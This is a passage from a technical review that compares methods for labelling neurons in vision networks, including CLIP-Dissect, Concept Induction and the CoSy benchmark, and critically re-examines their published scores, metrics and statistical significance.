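| CLIP-Dissect | CIFAR-100 | 20,000 words | 0.730 | 0.366 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 1,000 class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |

CLIP-Dissect beats both baselines in every row, but it never uses the same combination of images and concept set as Network Dissection. With 20,000 words, switching from ImageNet to Broden images lowers CLIP-Dissect's CLIP cos by 0.05 and its mpnet cos by 0.13. Subtracting these drops from its scores with Broden concepts gives 0.69 and 0.29, almost exactly Network Dissection's scores. The choice of images could therefore explain CLIP-Dissect's whole lead over Network Dissection on this network, though this estimate is rough because the drops may differ with a smaller concept set.

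The second test, on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, is fairer because both methods used Broden for the images and the concepts. Of the 365 class names, 267 are in Broden. Among the neurons for those 267 classes, Network Dissection found the exact name for 117 (44%) and CLIP-Dissect for 155 (58%). CLIP-Dissect also scored higher on CLIP cos (0.911 to 0.889) and mpnet cos (0.702 to 0.670). The gap in accuracy is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. CLIP-Dissect achieved these results without the human annotations that Network Dissection relies on.

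However, the test doesn't use Network Dissection's main strength, which is comparing a neuron's activation map with the marked regions of an image. An output neuron has no activation map because it gives one number for the whole image. The result therefore doesn't show which method is better for a hidden neuron that responds to a small part of the image.

### The effect of the scoring rule

Oikarinen and Weng also ran CLIP-Dissect with each of its four rules on the ResNet-50. These are the results for two of the image sets:

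| Rule | Accuracy, ImageNet images | Accuracy, Broden images | mpnet cos, ImageNet images | mpnet cos, Broden images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.282 | 0.215 |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 57.5% | 0.490 | 0.386 |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 47.1% | 0.530 | 0.388 |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 70.5% | 0.526 | 0.395 |

Only the rule changes within each column. On ImageNet images, accuracy ranges from 15.9% to 95.0%, a much larger difference than the 14 points between CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on Places365. Anyone who had tested CLIP-Dissect only with cosine similarity would have concluded that the method doesn't work. Oikarinen and Weng also found that cosine similarity adequately labeled only one of eight example hidden neurons.

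The order of the other rules depends on the metric. On ImageNet images, WPMI beats SoftWPMI on mpnet cos, 0.530 to 0.526, but loses on accuracy, 87% to 95%. Oikarinen and Weng give no standard errors to help judge whether such gaps could be due to chance, but *WWW* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports them for its own run of the test on 1,000 output neurons. These standard errors are mostly about 0.003 for CLIP cos and between 0.004 and 0.008 for mpnet cos. As a rule of thumb, a gap of less than 0.01 in CLIP cos or 0.02 in mpnet cos could be due to chance. A neuron-by-neuron comparison could detect smaller differences, but it would need the individual scores.

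By this standard, WPMI's lead of 0.004 on mpnet cos is not evidence that it is better. SoftWPMI's lead of 8 points in accuracy is about six times its standard error. With CIFAR-100 images, SoftWPMI is also ahead in both accuracy (46% to 24%) and mpnet cos (0.366 to 0.346). The evidence therefore favours SoftWPMI.

The metrics' disagreement over rank reorder and WPMI is harder to dismiss, because rank reorder has higher accuracy but lower mpnet cos on all four image sets that Oikarinen and Weng tried. With CIFAR-100 images, for example, rank reorder has an accuracy of 36% and an mpnet cos of 0.325, compared with 24% and 0.346 for WPMI.

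The cause may be the concept set rather than the metric. Oikarinen and Weng measured accuracy with the 1,000 class names as the concept set, but mpnet cos with 20,000 common words. One rule could be better at picking the right name from a list that contains it, and another at finding a close substitute when the name is missing. Reporting mpnet cos for the labels chosen from the class names would separate the two explanations.

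### When the two text encoders disagree

In the ResNet-50 table, MILAN beats Network Dissection on CLIP cos and loses on mpnet cos. Here each method has a fixed set of labels, so only the text encoder can be responsible. Ahn and colleagues reran both methods, as did Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, and the reversal appeared each time:

| Source | CLIP cos, MILAN | CLIP cos, Network Dissection | mpnet cos, MILAN | mpnet cos, Network Dissection |
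|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and Weng | 0.708 | 0.693 | 0.279 | 0.295 |
| Ahn and colleagues | 0.730 | 0.723 | 0.249 | 0.299 |
| Ji and colleagues | 0.719 | 0.707 | 0.309 | 0.326 |

Some of these gaps are so small that they could be chance on their own. The three runs use the same architecture and classes, so they aren't fully independent. Still, their agreement suggests that the reversal is real. It matters little in practice, because neither method does well here. Ahn and colleagues found that each gave the exact class name for about one neuron in a thousand.

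They also report a much larger reversal, though they don't comment on it. One alternative to their own method labels each neuron with the word whose CLIP embedding is closest, in straight-line distance, to those of the neuron's top images. These labels had a CLIP cos of 0.63, compared with 0.72 for Network Dissection, but an mpnet cos of 0.39, compared with 0.30. Both gaps are about 0.09, far more than chance would produce. The choice of encoder can therefore strongly affect which labels score as closer to the class names.

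CLIP cos scores are also hard to interpret on their own, because even methods with almost no exact matches reach 0.7. The mpnet scores spread over a wider range. They also come from a different model than the one CLIP-Dissect uses to choose its labels, whereas CLIP cos is computed with CLIP's own text encoder. This makes mpnet cos safer for comparing CLIP-based methods with others.

Text similarity can also reward vague labels. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) compared several methods' labels for hidden neurons with the human descriptions collected for MILAN. Labeling every neuron "depictions" scored higher than any of the methods. They attribute this to noise in the descriptions and disagreement among the people who wrote them, and conclude that the dataset can't serve as a source of correct labels. Class names are more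 consistent, so the problem should be smaller for output neurons. Adding a constant label as a baseline would be an easy way to check.

### Do the results carry over to hidden neurons?

Output neurons are unusually easy to label, especially when the concept set contains the class names. The task is then to choose the right name from 1,000 options, and mpnet cos rises from 0.53 to 0.97.

The wrong labels are fairly close in meaning to the correct class names. Since 95% of the labels are exactly right, the other 5% must have an average mpnet cos of about 0.49 for the overall average to be 0.975. Many class names aren't in the list of common words, so the highest possible score with that list is lower, and 0.53 could be close to it or far from it.

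The settings also suit this test. WPMI uses 28 images, a number tuned on these neurons, and each class has 50 validation images, so all 28 can come from the neuron's own class. That number may be a poor choice for a hidden neuron that responds to a texture found in thousands of images, or to several unrelated things. The tuning can't explain SoftWPMI's lead over WPMI, however, since CLIP-Dissect describes WPMI as the rule tuned on these neurons.

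Oikarinen and Weng also checked CLIP-Dissect's labels for hidden neurons. Two evaluators compared each label with the neuron's top ten images, scoring a match as 1, a partial match as 0.5 and a mismatch as 0. Randomly chosen neurons had an average score of 0.66, with layer averages ranging from 0.82 in the first layer of the ResNet-50 to 0.41 in a middle layer of the ResNet-18. In a larger study, crowd workers gave the labels an average of 3.57 out of 5, versus 2.61 for randomly chosen words. The labels are clearly better than chance, but these results are far below 95% accuracy.

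Another check compares methods on hidden neurons without raters. For each image, the program finds the neuron in the second-to-last layer that contributes most to the predicted class, measured as activation times connection weight. It then guesses the class whose name is most similar to that neuron's label. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, compared with 3.4% for Network Dissection and 2.3% for MILAN.

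This supports CLIP-Dissect's lead on hidden neurons too, but the check favours labels that resemble class names. If a neuron detects stripes and contributes to "zebra", the label "zebra" gives the right answer, while the more accurate "stripes" may not. Oikarinen and Weng describe a first-layer neuron that CLIP-Dissect labelled "zebra", although the neuron probably just detects stripes.

The strongest reason for doubt comes from Describe-and-Dissect, the method Bai and colleagues introduced. One model captions a neuron's top images, and a language model summarises the captions into five candidate labels. The method then generates images of each candidate and selects a label mainly by how strongly these images activate the neuron.

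On output neurons, Bai and colleagues compared Describe-and-Dissect only with MILAN. Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.760 on CLIP cos and 0.459 on mpnet cos, compared with 0.708 and 0.279 for MILAN. They left out CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection because, they argued, a concept set can contain the class names or close equivalents, which would be unfair to methods that generate their own descriptions. MILAN's scores are identical to those in the CLIP-Dissect paper, which suggests that both papers used the same grading method. If so, CLIP-Dissect with 20,000 common words outperforms Describe-and-Dissect, scoring 0.790 on CLIP cos and 0.526 on mpnet cos.

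Human raters preferred Describe-and-Dissect's labels for hidden neurons. Bai and colleagues showed crowd workers the top ten images for each of 800 neurons in a ResNet-50, along with labels from four methods. The workers rated Describe-and-Dissect's labels 4.15 out of 5 on average and CLIP-Dissect's 3.67. They chose Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best of the four 51% of the time and CLIP-Dissect's 23% of the time. A smaller study on a ResNet-18 had a similar result.

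This reversal doesn't prove the output-neuron test is wrong. Like the raters of Network Dissection's labels, the workers saw only top images and could have accepted a label that was too broad. The images were also the ones Describe-and-Dissect had selected for its own captions.

But class names are mostly names of objects, so the test gives little credit for describing anything more complex, which seems to matter in hidden layers. When Bai and colleagues replaced the free captions with single words from the list of 20,000, mpnet cos on output neurons fell only from 0.459 to 0.447, a gap that could be chance. In the intermediate layers, however, they found that single words limited the descriptions significantly.

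### Later methods on the same test

WWW, from Ahn and colleagues, also uses CLIP to match words with a neuron's top images, but it can keep several labels per neuron. Whether it beats CLIP-Dissect on mpnet cos depends on the concept set and the network. With 80,000 nouns as the concept set, WWW scored 0.695 and CLIP-Dissect 0.685. Ahn and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, although it is about the size of the standard errors. With the 1,000 class names, CLIP-Dissect was ahead by 0.838 to 0.833, effectively a tie. With Broden's concepts, WWW led clearly, by 0.441 to 0.343. On the Places365 network, with the class names as concepts, CLIP-Dissect led clearly, by 0.869 to 0.820.

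The number of labels a method keeps can also affect its score. WWW computes a word's average similarity to the top images, subtracts the similarity between those images and the phrase "a photo of", and keeps every word that scores at least 95% of the maximum. Because the subtraction is the same for every word, it doesn't affect which word ranks first, but it can change how many words pass the threshold. For example, if the two best words score 0.30 and 0.29 without the subtraction, the threshold is 0.285 and both pass. After subtracting 0.20, they score 0.10 and 0.09, and only the first passes the new threshold of 0.095.

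Ahn and colleagues found that adding this step raised mpnet cos from 0.61 to 0.69. If their program follows the formula, the top label stays the same, so the whole improvement must come from the number of labels kept.

With ImageNet images and the class names as the concept set, Ahn and colleagues found an mpnet cos of 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, while Oikarinen and Weng found 0.97. Ahn and colleagues also report exact matches for 93% of the neurons. An exact match scores 1, so with a single label per neuron the average should be about 0.93 or higher. They may have averaged over several labels, or over several names for the same class, which may help explain why the two papers' scores differ.

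Scores also vary in a more ordinary setting, with ImageNet images and Broden's concepts. CLIP-Dissect's mpnet cos on an ImageNet ResNet-50 is then 0.420 according to Oikarinen and Weng, 0.343 according to Ahn and colleagues, and 0.454 according to Ji and colleagues. As with the CoSy scores in the first section, this spread is larger than many differences between methods within a single paper.

Ji and colleagues ran the test to compare CLIP-Dissect with their own method, SIEVE, which crops the most active regions from a neuron's top images, clusters them and labels each cluster. On mpnet cos, CLIP-Dissect led by 0.454 to 0.445 with Broden's concepts and SIEVE led by 0.455 to 0.446 with 3,000 common words, but neither gap is large enough to matter. In the second-to-last layer, SIEVE had a large lead on generated images, but SIEVE uses the same kind of test to filter its own labels.

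*SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) uses the positions that CLIP-Dissect discards. It masks the images so that CLIP matches words only to the regions important to the neuron, and it evaluates the labels with human raters and generated images. Output neurons would have been of little use for testing this improvement because they have no activation map from which to make a mask.

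## Concept Induction: hidden neurons of a scene classifier, checked with new photographs

A hidden neuron has no class name to compare its label with, but researchers can test the label by checking whether new pictures of the concept activate the neuron. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues at Kansas State University (2026) use this test in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*. They label the hidden neurons of a scene classifier with *Concept Induction*, a method based on formal logic, and compare the results with labels from CLIP-Dissect and from GPT-4, a language model.

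### From annotated objects to a label

The classifier is a ResNet50V2 trained on pictures from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have marked and named the objects. It sorts pictures into ten scenes, such as bathroom, street and skyscraper, and classifies about 86% of validation pictures correctly. Its last hidden layer has 64 neurons, each of which outputs one number per picture. Fourteen never activated, leaving 50 to label.

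Concept Induction goes through these steps for each neuron:

1. Run 1,370 ADE20K pictures through the network and find the neuron's maximum activation.
2. Put the pictures that reach at least 80% of this maximum in a positive set P and those at or below 20% in a negative set N. Leave out the rest.
3. Match the name of every object in these pictures to an identically spelled class in a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.
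4. Search for a class, or a combination of classes, that fits the pictures in P and doesn't fit those in N.

A program called ECII does the search. If the hierarchy lists skyscrapers as a kind of building, ECII can infer that a picture with a skyscraper also fits "building". A label can be a pair, such as "mountain, bushes", which means both are present.

ECII ranks each candidate E by its *coverage*:

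coverage(E) = (pictures in P that fit E + pictures in N that don't fit E) / (all pictures in P and N)

Suppose P has 10 pictures and N has 90:

| Candidate | Fits in P | Fits in N | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 8 | 2 | (8 + 88)/100 = 0.96 |
| road | 10 | 30 | (10 + 60)/100 = 0.70 |
| jar | 0 | 0 | (0 + 90)/100 = 0.90 |

"Crosswalk" correctly ranks first, but "jar" ranks second although none of the pictures shows a jar. When N is much larger than P, a concept can get high coverage just by being rare. Averaging the two success rates would avoid this, giving "crosswalk" a score of 0.89, "road" 0.83 and "jar" 0.50.

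The real scores show the same weakness. All 50 labels had a coverage of at least 0.96. The label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new photographs retrieved for it activated the neuron. Coverage alone is therefore weak evidence for a label, and the method relies on the check that follows.

### Checking the label

Dalal and colleagues check each label in four steps:

1. Search Google Images for the label and download up to 200 photographs.
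2. Using 80% of them, compute the *target share*, which is the share that activate the neuron. Compute the *non-target share* in the same way from the photographs retrieved for other labels.
3. Call the label *confirmed* if the target share is at least 80%, whatever the non-target share.
4. Using the remaining 20% of the photographs, test whether the target photographs activate the neuron more strongly than the others.

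Neuron 1 was labeled "crosswalk". It activated for 165 of the first 186 crosswalk photographs, a target share of 89%, and for 29% of the non-target photographs. It also activated for 43 of the remaining 47 crosswalk photographs.

The last step ranks all the photographs by activation and uses the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether the target photographs rank higher than chance would explain. Dividing the U statistic by the number of pairs of one target and one non-target photograph gives the activation AUC. Dalal and colleagues call the target share "recall", but in the terms used here it is a form of precision.

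Unlike ADE20K's annotations, the new photographs were not used to choose the label, but they come from a search engine, which may return pictures of something else. When Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) used an early version of the method in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, their search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name, and they kept them. Such photographs can lower the target share of a correct label. The style of the images also matters. Most of the crosswalk images that they show as failing to activate neuron 1 were computer-generated.

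### Comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

CLIP-Dissect again chose from 20,000 common words. GPT-4 received lists of the objects in the positive pictures and in one negative picture per scene class. It had to name objects or scenes that distinguished the positive pictures from the negative ones. Each label then went through the same check with its own photographs.

| | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
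|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Of these, significant at p < 0.05 | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Distinct confirmed labels | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Distinct significant labels | 18 | 5 | 14 |

The last row is a recount from the published results for each neuron. Dalal and colleagues give 12 for GPT-4, apparently because they subtracted the two neurons that failed the test, but the labels of those neurons, "Living Room" and "Urban Street Scene", also belong to other neurons that passed. One of the two failures is probably due to a misprint, since the paper pairs a z-score of −2.4 with a p-value of 0.164 and the correct value is about 0.016.

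Dalal and colleagues conclude that Concept Induction performs best, partly because it produced the most distinct labels. But GPT-4 found a confirmed label for more neurons, which matters more to someone who wants to know what a given neuron does. If several neurons respond to bathrooms, they should all get the same label, even though that lowers the number of distinct labels. Synonyms, such as GPT-4's "Bathroom" and "Bathroom Interior", also inflate that number.

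GPT-4 had an advantage in vocabulary because it could name whole scenes, whereas Concept Induction links pictures to the hierarchy only through the objects in them (*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, 2024). The neurons feed into an output layer that distinguishes bathrooms from bedrooms, so scene names should fit them well. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, though, since CLIP-Dissect could also choose words for scenes. It labelled seven neurons "restaurants", none of which was confirmed. For one of them, neuron 8, the target share was 24% for "restaurants", 99% for GPT-4's "Bathroom" and 100% for Concept Induction's "shower stall, cistern". Dalal and colleagues name WPMI as CLIP-Dissect's scoring rule, so SoftWPMI, which did better on output neurons, might have narrowed the gap.

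They also trained a classifier for each concept to detect it from the activations of all 64 neurons. With linear classifiers, the average accuracy was 0.915 for Concept Induction's concepts, 0.916 for CLIP-Dissect's and 0.876 for GPT-4's. They point out that the best 22 of Concept Induction's 69 concepts average 0.96, but this compares its best concepts with all 22 of CLIP-Dissect's. The accuracy measures whether the layer as a whole carries information about a concept, not whether a particular neuron has the right label.

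In a separate study, people chose between lists of concepts that described the difference between two sets of pictures. They preferred GPT-4's list to ECII's 63% of the time, and they preferred a human-written list to GPT-4's 69% of the time. The lists didn't describe neurons, so the study is evidence about how understandable the concepts are rather than how well they fit a network.

### Three confirmed labels for one neuron

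A label can pass both parts of the check and still be a poor description. Neuron 18 received a different label from each method, and all three passed. These are the results on the photographs held back for the statistical test:

| Method | Label | Target share | Non-target share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | slope | 91% | 69% | 0.02 |
| CLIP-Dissect | dining | 95% | 77% | < 0.0001 |
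| GPT-4 | Outdoor Scenery | 100% | 76% | < 0.0001 |

Dining rooms and outdoor scenery have little in common, but the neuron activates on about three quarters of all the photographs, so it can easily activate on 80% of the target photographs. The statistical test only checks whether the neuron responds more strongly to the target photographs than to a mixture of others, which can be true of many concepts at once.

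The p-value also doesn't measure how strong the preference is. Calculated from the z-score and the number of photographs, the activation AUC for "slope" is about 0.60, where 0.50 would be chance. With more photographs, the same weak preference would give a much smaller p-value.

A neuron can have a strong preference for its labelled concept and still activate on most other photographs. Neuron 43 is labelled "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway. Its AUC is about 0.78 and its p-value is below 0.00001, yet it activated on 85% of the non-target photographs, compared with 97.5% of the target ones. Someone who knew only that the neuron was active would learn little about whether the picture showed a central reservation.

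A stricter criterion could require a large gap between the two shares. In the first set of photographs, the target share exceeds the non-target share by at least 50 percentage points for 12 of GPT-4's labels, 5 of Concept Induction's and 1 of CLIP-Dissect's. This comparison is also imperfect because each method has different non-target photographs. For example, pictures retrieved for "Bathroom Interior" count as non-target for "Bathroom". Photographs of skyscrapers likewise count as non-target for "building", the only confirmed Concept Induction label that failed the statistical test.

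### How the cut-off and the pass mark change the count

The number of confirmed labels depends on what counts as activation, which seems to be any value above zero. The notes to the result tables give a cut-off of 80% of the neuron's maximum, but a later table in the same article lists identical shares for a cut-off of zero. A cut-off of zero would also explain why over half of the non-target photographs counted as activating neuron 8, although their median activation was only 0.32, compared with 5.34 for the target photographs.

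A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Three neurons each have a maximum activation of 10, and each is tested on five pictures of its concept. Neuron A's activations are 9, 8, 7, 7 and 6; neuron B's are 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1; and neuron C's are 9, 9, 7, 0 and 0.

| Cut-off | Target share, A | Target share, B | Target share, C | Confirmed at 80% | Confirmed at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
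| Above 0 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 2 | 3 |
| Above 20% of maximum | 100% | 60% | 60% | 1 | 3 |
| Above 60% of maximum | 80% | 20% | 60% | 1 | 2 |

A higher cut-off can never raise a target share, so it can only reduce the count. It can also change how the labels rank. B ranks above C at the lowest cut-off but below it at the highest.

The published target shares allow the same exercise with the pass mark. The table gives the number of neurons that would have a confirmed label at each mark, with the number of distinct labels in brackets:

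| Pass mark | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 (23) | 10 (6) | 31 (15) |
| 80% | 20 (19) | 8 (5) | 27 (14) |
| 90% | 12 (11) | 7 (5) | 20 (12) |
| 95% | 8 (7) | 4 (3) | 9 (7) |

GPT-4 has the most confirmed neurons at every threshold, but Concept Induction's lead in distinct labels disappears at 90%. Dalal and colleagues call their 80% threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

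*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) keeps the 80% pass mark. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) applies the method to sound and counts a neuron as active above 60% of its maximum. Counts of confirmed labels are not comparable between studies that use different cut-offs.

### Error margins

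The group's *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) examines how often a neuron activates when its concept is absent. It computes this non-target share at four cut-offs and calls it the label's *error margin*. For the central reservation neuron, the error margin falls from 85% at a cut-off of zero to 58%, 20% and 3% at cut-offs of 20%, 40% and 60% of the maximum. A strict cut-off thus removes most false alarms, but it must also miss some central reservations. The study reports target shares only for a cut-off of zero, so it is unknown how many are missed.

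Combining neurons also reduces false activations. Neuron 22, labelled "skyscraper", activated on 99% of skyscraper photographs and 55% of others. Four neurons with related labels were all active on 81% of skyscraper photographs but only 13% of others. This supports the group's view that a layer spreads information across several neurons.

To see whether the margins hold for other pictures, they took 1,050 images from ADE20K and paid crowd workers to add missing labels. They conclude that the margins hold, because non-target shares tended to be lower on these images. The full results in the 2026 article support this only for the looser cut-offs:

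| Cut-off | Concepts with a higher non-target share on ADE20K, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | 5 |
| Above 20% of maximum | 5 |
| Above 40% of maximum | 15 |
| Above 60% of maximum | 18 |

At the strictest cut-off, more than half of the concepts exceed their margin, though often by less than one percentage point. Dalal and colleagues' statistical analysis partly obscures this, because it treats 23 concepts as confirmed at that cut-off when the two sets of pictures differ significantly, even though the share is higher on ADE20K for 11 of them.

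They also misinterpret the margin. The neuron labelled "buffet" has a margin of 12.4% at the 20% cut-off, and they infer that "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases where the neuron activates this strongly. But the margin is the share of pictures without a buffet that activate the neuron, so it doesn't measure how often the label is wrong when the neuron activates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures show a buffet. The neuron would activate on about 1,225 of the other 9,900. Even if it also activated on all 100 buffets, 92% of its activations would be false alarms. The chance that the label is right when the neuron activates is its recall, which depends on how common the concept is. The margin was also too low for this neuron, which activated on 25.8% of the ADE20K pictures without a buffet.

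### Other training targets

All of these results come from one trained network. Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler repeated the procedure on five newly trained networks in *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*. With the original ten scenes, 15 neurons had a label that passed both the 80% mark and the statistical test, compared with 19 in the first study. Two other sets of ten scenes gave 17 and 15, all thirty scenes together gave 19, and fifty scenes gave only 7. The researchers suggest that with so many classes, neurons may respond to several classes at once, and that some of the added scenes had too few pictures.

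The method can therefore find labels that pass in other networks, but the counts need the same caution as before. In the second set, 10 of the 17 successful labels were "Mountain", so only 8 distinct labels passed. One mountain neuron activated on every mountain photograph in the final test and on 91% of the other photographs. The statistical test did reject a neuron labelled "counter and bulletin board", which had a target share of 97.5% and a non-target share of 96.9%.

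When the group retrained the network on the original scenes, the label of neuron 22 changed from "skyscraper" to "bus and autobus". They attribute this to randomness in training and to Concept Induction's sensitivity to small changes in activation. But neuron 22 may respond to different things in the retrained network, so the new label doesn't show that the method is unstable. Relabelling the same network with different pictures would test the method's stability directly.

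All five replications used the same architecture, the same layer and pictures from ADE20K. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) extends the method to three depths of a network and replaces the lists of objects with measurements of image patches, which removes the need for annotated objects.

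## CoSy: generated images as a test of any text label

CoSy, the benchmark that Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests a label with images generated from it. It can therefore test any label that an image generator can depict, including free-form descriptions that no annotated dataset covers. Concept Induction's labels were tested with photographs from a search engine, which sometimes returned something other than the named concept.

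### From a label to two scores

The test has three steps:

1. Put the label into a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of [label]", and generate 50 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, a freely available image generator. For networks that classify scenes, the prompt is "photo of [label]".
2. Record the neuron's average activation on each generated picture and on each photograph in a control set, usually the validation images of the network's own dataset.
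3. Compare the two groups of activations.

If a₁ to aₙ are the activations on the control photographs and b₁ to bₘ those on the generated pictures, the two metrics are

AUC = (number of pairs with aᵢ < bⱼ) / (n · m)

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / (standard deviation of a)

An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is the maximum. MAD is 0 when the two averages are equal and has no upper limit. Dividing by the standard deviation makes MAD comparable across neurons with different activation scales.

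The metrics can disagree about which label is better. Suppose a neuron's activations on four control photographs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and each of two labels has three generated pictures:

| Label | Activations on generated pictures | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 3, 3, 3 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| candle | 9, 9, 0 | 0.67 | 6.1 |

AUC depends only on which activation in each pair is higher, so stronger activations couldn't improve the perfect score for "lamp". MAD depends on the size of the activations, so two very strong responses to candles outweigh the one failure. For the same reason, a few neurons with very high MAD can raise a method's average over a layer.

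Generating the images is slow. Kopf and colleagues needed about 12 minutes on three graphics processors for three labels. At that rate, one label for each of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer would take more than five days. Published comparisons use samples of 50 to 200 neurons.

### Checks on the generated pictures

The scores are meaningful only if a neuron responds to a generated image of a submarine much as it would to a photograph of one. Kopf and colleagues checked this mainly with ImageNet classes, for which real photographs exist.

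CoSy first compared two image generators and five prompts by using CLIP embeddings to measure how similar the generated pictures were to photographs of the same class. The close-up prompt did best, with a similarity of 0.72, and "a painting of" did worst, with 0.64. The other three prompts scored 0.70 or 0.71, so the exact wording hardly matters as long as the result looks like a photograph. However, the close-up prompt also produced more uniform pictures, with an average similarity to each other of 0.89, compared with 0.84 for "photo of". A label's score may therefore depend on a narrow range of the ways its concept can appear.

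Next, CoSy examined output neurons in four networks. Generated pictures of a class activated its neuron slightly more than photographs did, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had between 0.44 and 0.49. Average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for the correct names and close to 0 for the random ones. Changing the generator's random seed barely changed the AUC of six classes.

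These checks show that CoSy can distinguish a correct class name from a random one, but comparing good methods requires finer distinctions. For one neuron in a later comparison by Zaigrajew and colleagues, LINE's label "hen" had an AUC of 0.96 and CLIP-Dissect's label "chicken" had 0.95. The checks provide no evidence that a gap of this size reflects a real difference in label quality. Object class names are also easier to depict than many of the labels given to hidden neurons.

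### The 2024 ranking

Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare CLIP-Dissect and the captioning model MILAN with two further methods:

- INVERT, which maximises AUC, needs photographs with labels for the whole picture but no marked regions. It can also combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT, but the comparisons described here limited it to single concepts unless stated otherwise.
- FALCON crops the most active regions from a neuron's top images and uses CLIP to find the best-matching captions in a collection of 400 million. It then removes concepts that also fit images with low activation. The quantity it maximises is the average CLIP similarity between crops and captions.

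The main comparison covered MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on 50 neurons from each of six networks. MILAN came last on every network, with an average AUC between 0.44 and 0.65. INVERT had the highest AUC on four networks and tied with CLIP-Dissect on another. CLIP-Dissect had the highest MAD on five networks.

Most of the gaps between CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are too small to trust with 50 neurons, but two networks are exceptions. On DINO, a vision transformer trained without class labels, CLIP-Dissect led by 0.95 to 0.73 on AUC and by 4.59 to 2.70 on MAD. On a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet, INVERT led by 0.89 to 0.78 on AUC. A ranking from one network may therefore not apply to another.

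Kopf and colleagues tested FALCON only in a separate experiment on a ResNet-18, where its AUC was about 0.5. FALCON's original rules limit it to neurons with enough strongly activating images and a close match in CLIP. Only 27 neurons in three layers met these conditions, so Kopf and colleagues switched the rules off to draw a random sample. This could have disadvantaged FALCON, but its MAD was also lower than that of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect on those 27 neurons.

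In the same test, all methods generally scored lower in earlier layers. The labels may be worse there, since the methods tended to name objects for neurons that seemed to respond to simple patterns. But image generators also have trouble producing an image of only a simple pattern, so a correct label could score badly, and CoSy can't separate these two causes.

### Three baselines in a circle

In 2026, Zaigrajew and colleagues used CoSy to test LINE, INVERT, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD). LINE and DnD both use generated images to choose labels, but LINE picks the label whose images have the highest average activation, while DnD picks the one whose images have the highest average rank.

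LINE starts with a scoreboard of ten class names, the five whose photographs activate the neuron most and five random ones. In each of ten rounds, the language model uses the scores to generate a new label, which LINE scores on five generated pictures. The model then generates a summary of the three best labels, and LINE returns whichever label has the highest score. For one neuron in a scene network, the best class names were "pool table" (0.88) and "dumbbell" (0.72). In the third round, the model generated "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored only 0.66, so LINE returned "weightlifting", which leaves out the neuron's response to pool tables.

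Besides AUC and MAD, Zaigrajew and colleagues report the correlation test from the first section, which uses real photographs and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. These are their results for the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the spread across 100 neurons:

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation (×10⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 ± 0.07 | 5.28 ± 2.10 | 0.81 ± 0.57 |
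| INVERT | 0.88 ± 0.15 | 2.81 ± 1.95 | 0.48 ± 0.51 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 ± 0.18 | 3.56 ± 2.52 | 0.33 ± 0.46 |
| DnD | 0.85 ± 0.18 | 3.40 ± 3.02 | 0.66 ± 0.47 |

LINE is first on all three metrics. INVERT is second on AUC, CLIP-Dissect on MAD and DnD on correlation.

One might try to settle this by counting how many metrics each method wins against each rival. INVERT beats CLIP-Dissect on AUC and correlation. CLIP-Dissect beats DnD on AUC and MAD. DnD beats INVERT on MAD and correlation. Every method wins one contest by two metrics to one and loses another by the same margin, so the majority produces a circle instead of an order. (Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.)

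The spreads show how much of the circle is reliable. With 100 neurons, the standard error of each average is a tenth of its spread. The next table divides each gap by its standard error, treating the methods' scores as independent. A gap smaller than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

| Pair | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVERT and CLIP-Dissect | INVERT by 0.4 | CLIP-Dissect by 2.4 | INVERT by 2.2 |
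| CLIP-Dissect and DnD | CLIP-Dissect by 0.8 | CLIP-Dissect by 0.4 | DnD by 5.0 |
| DnD and INVERT | INVERT by 1.3 | DnD by 1.6 | DnD by 2.6 |

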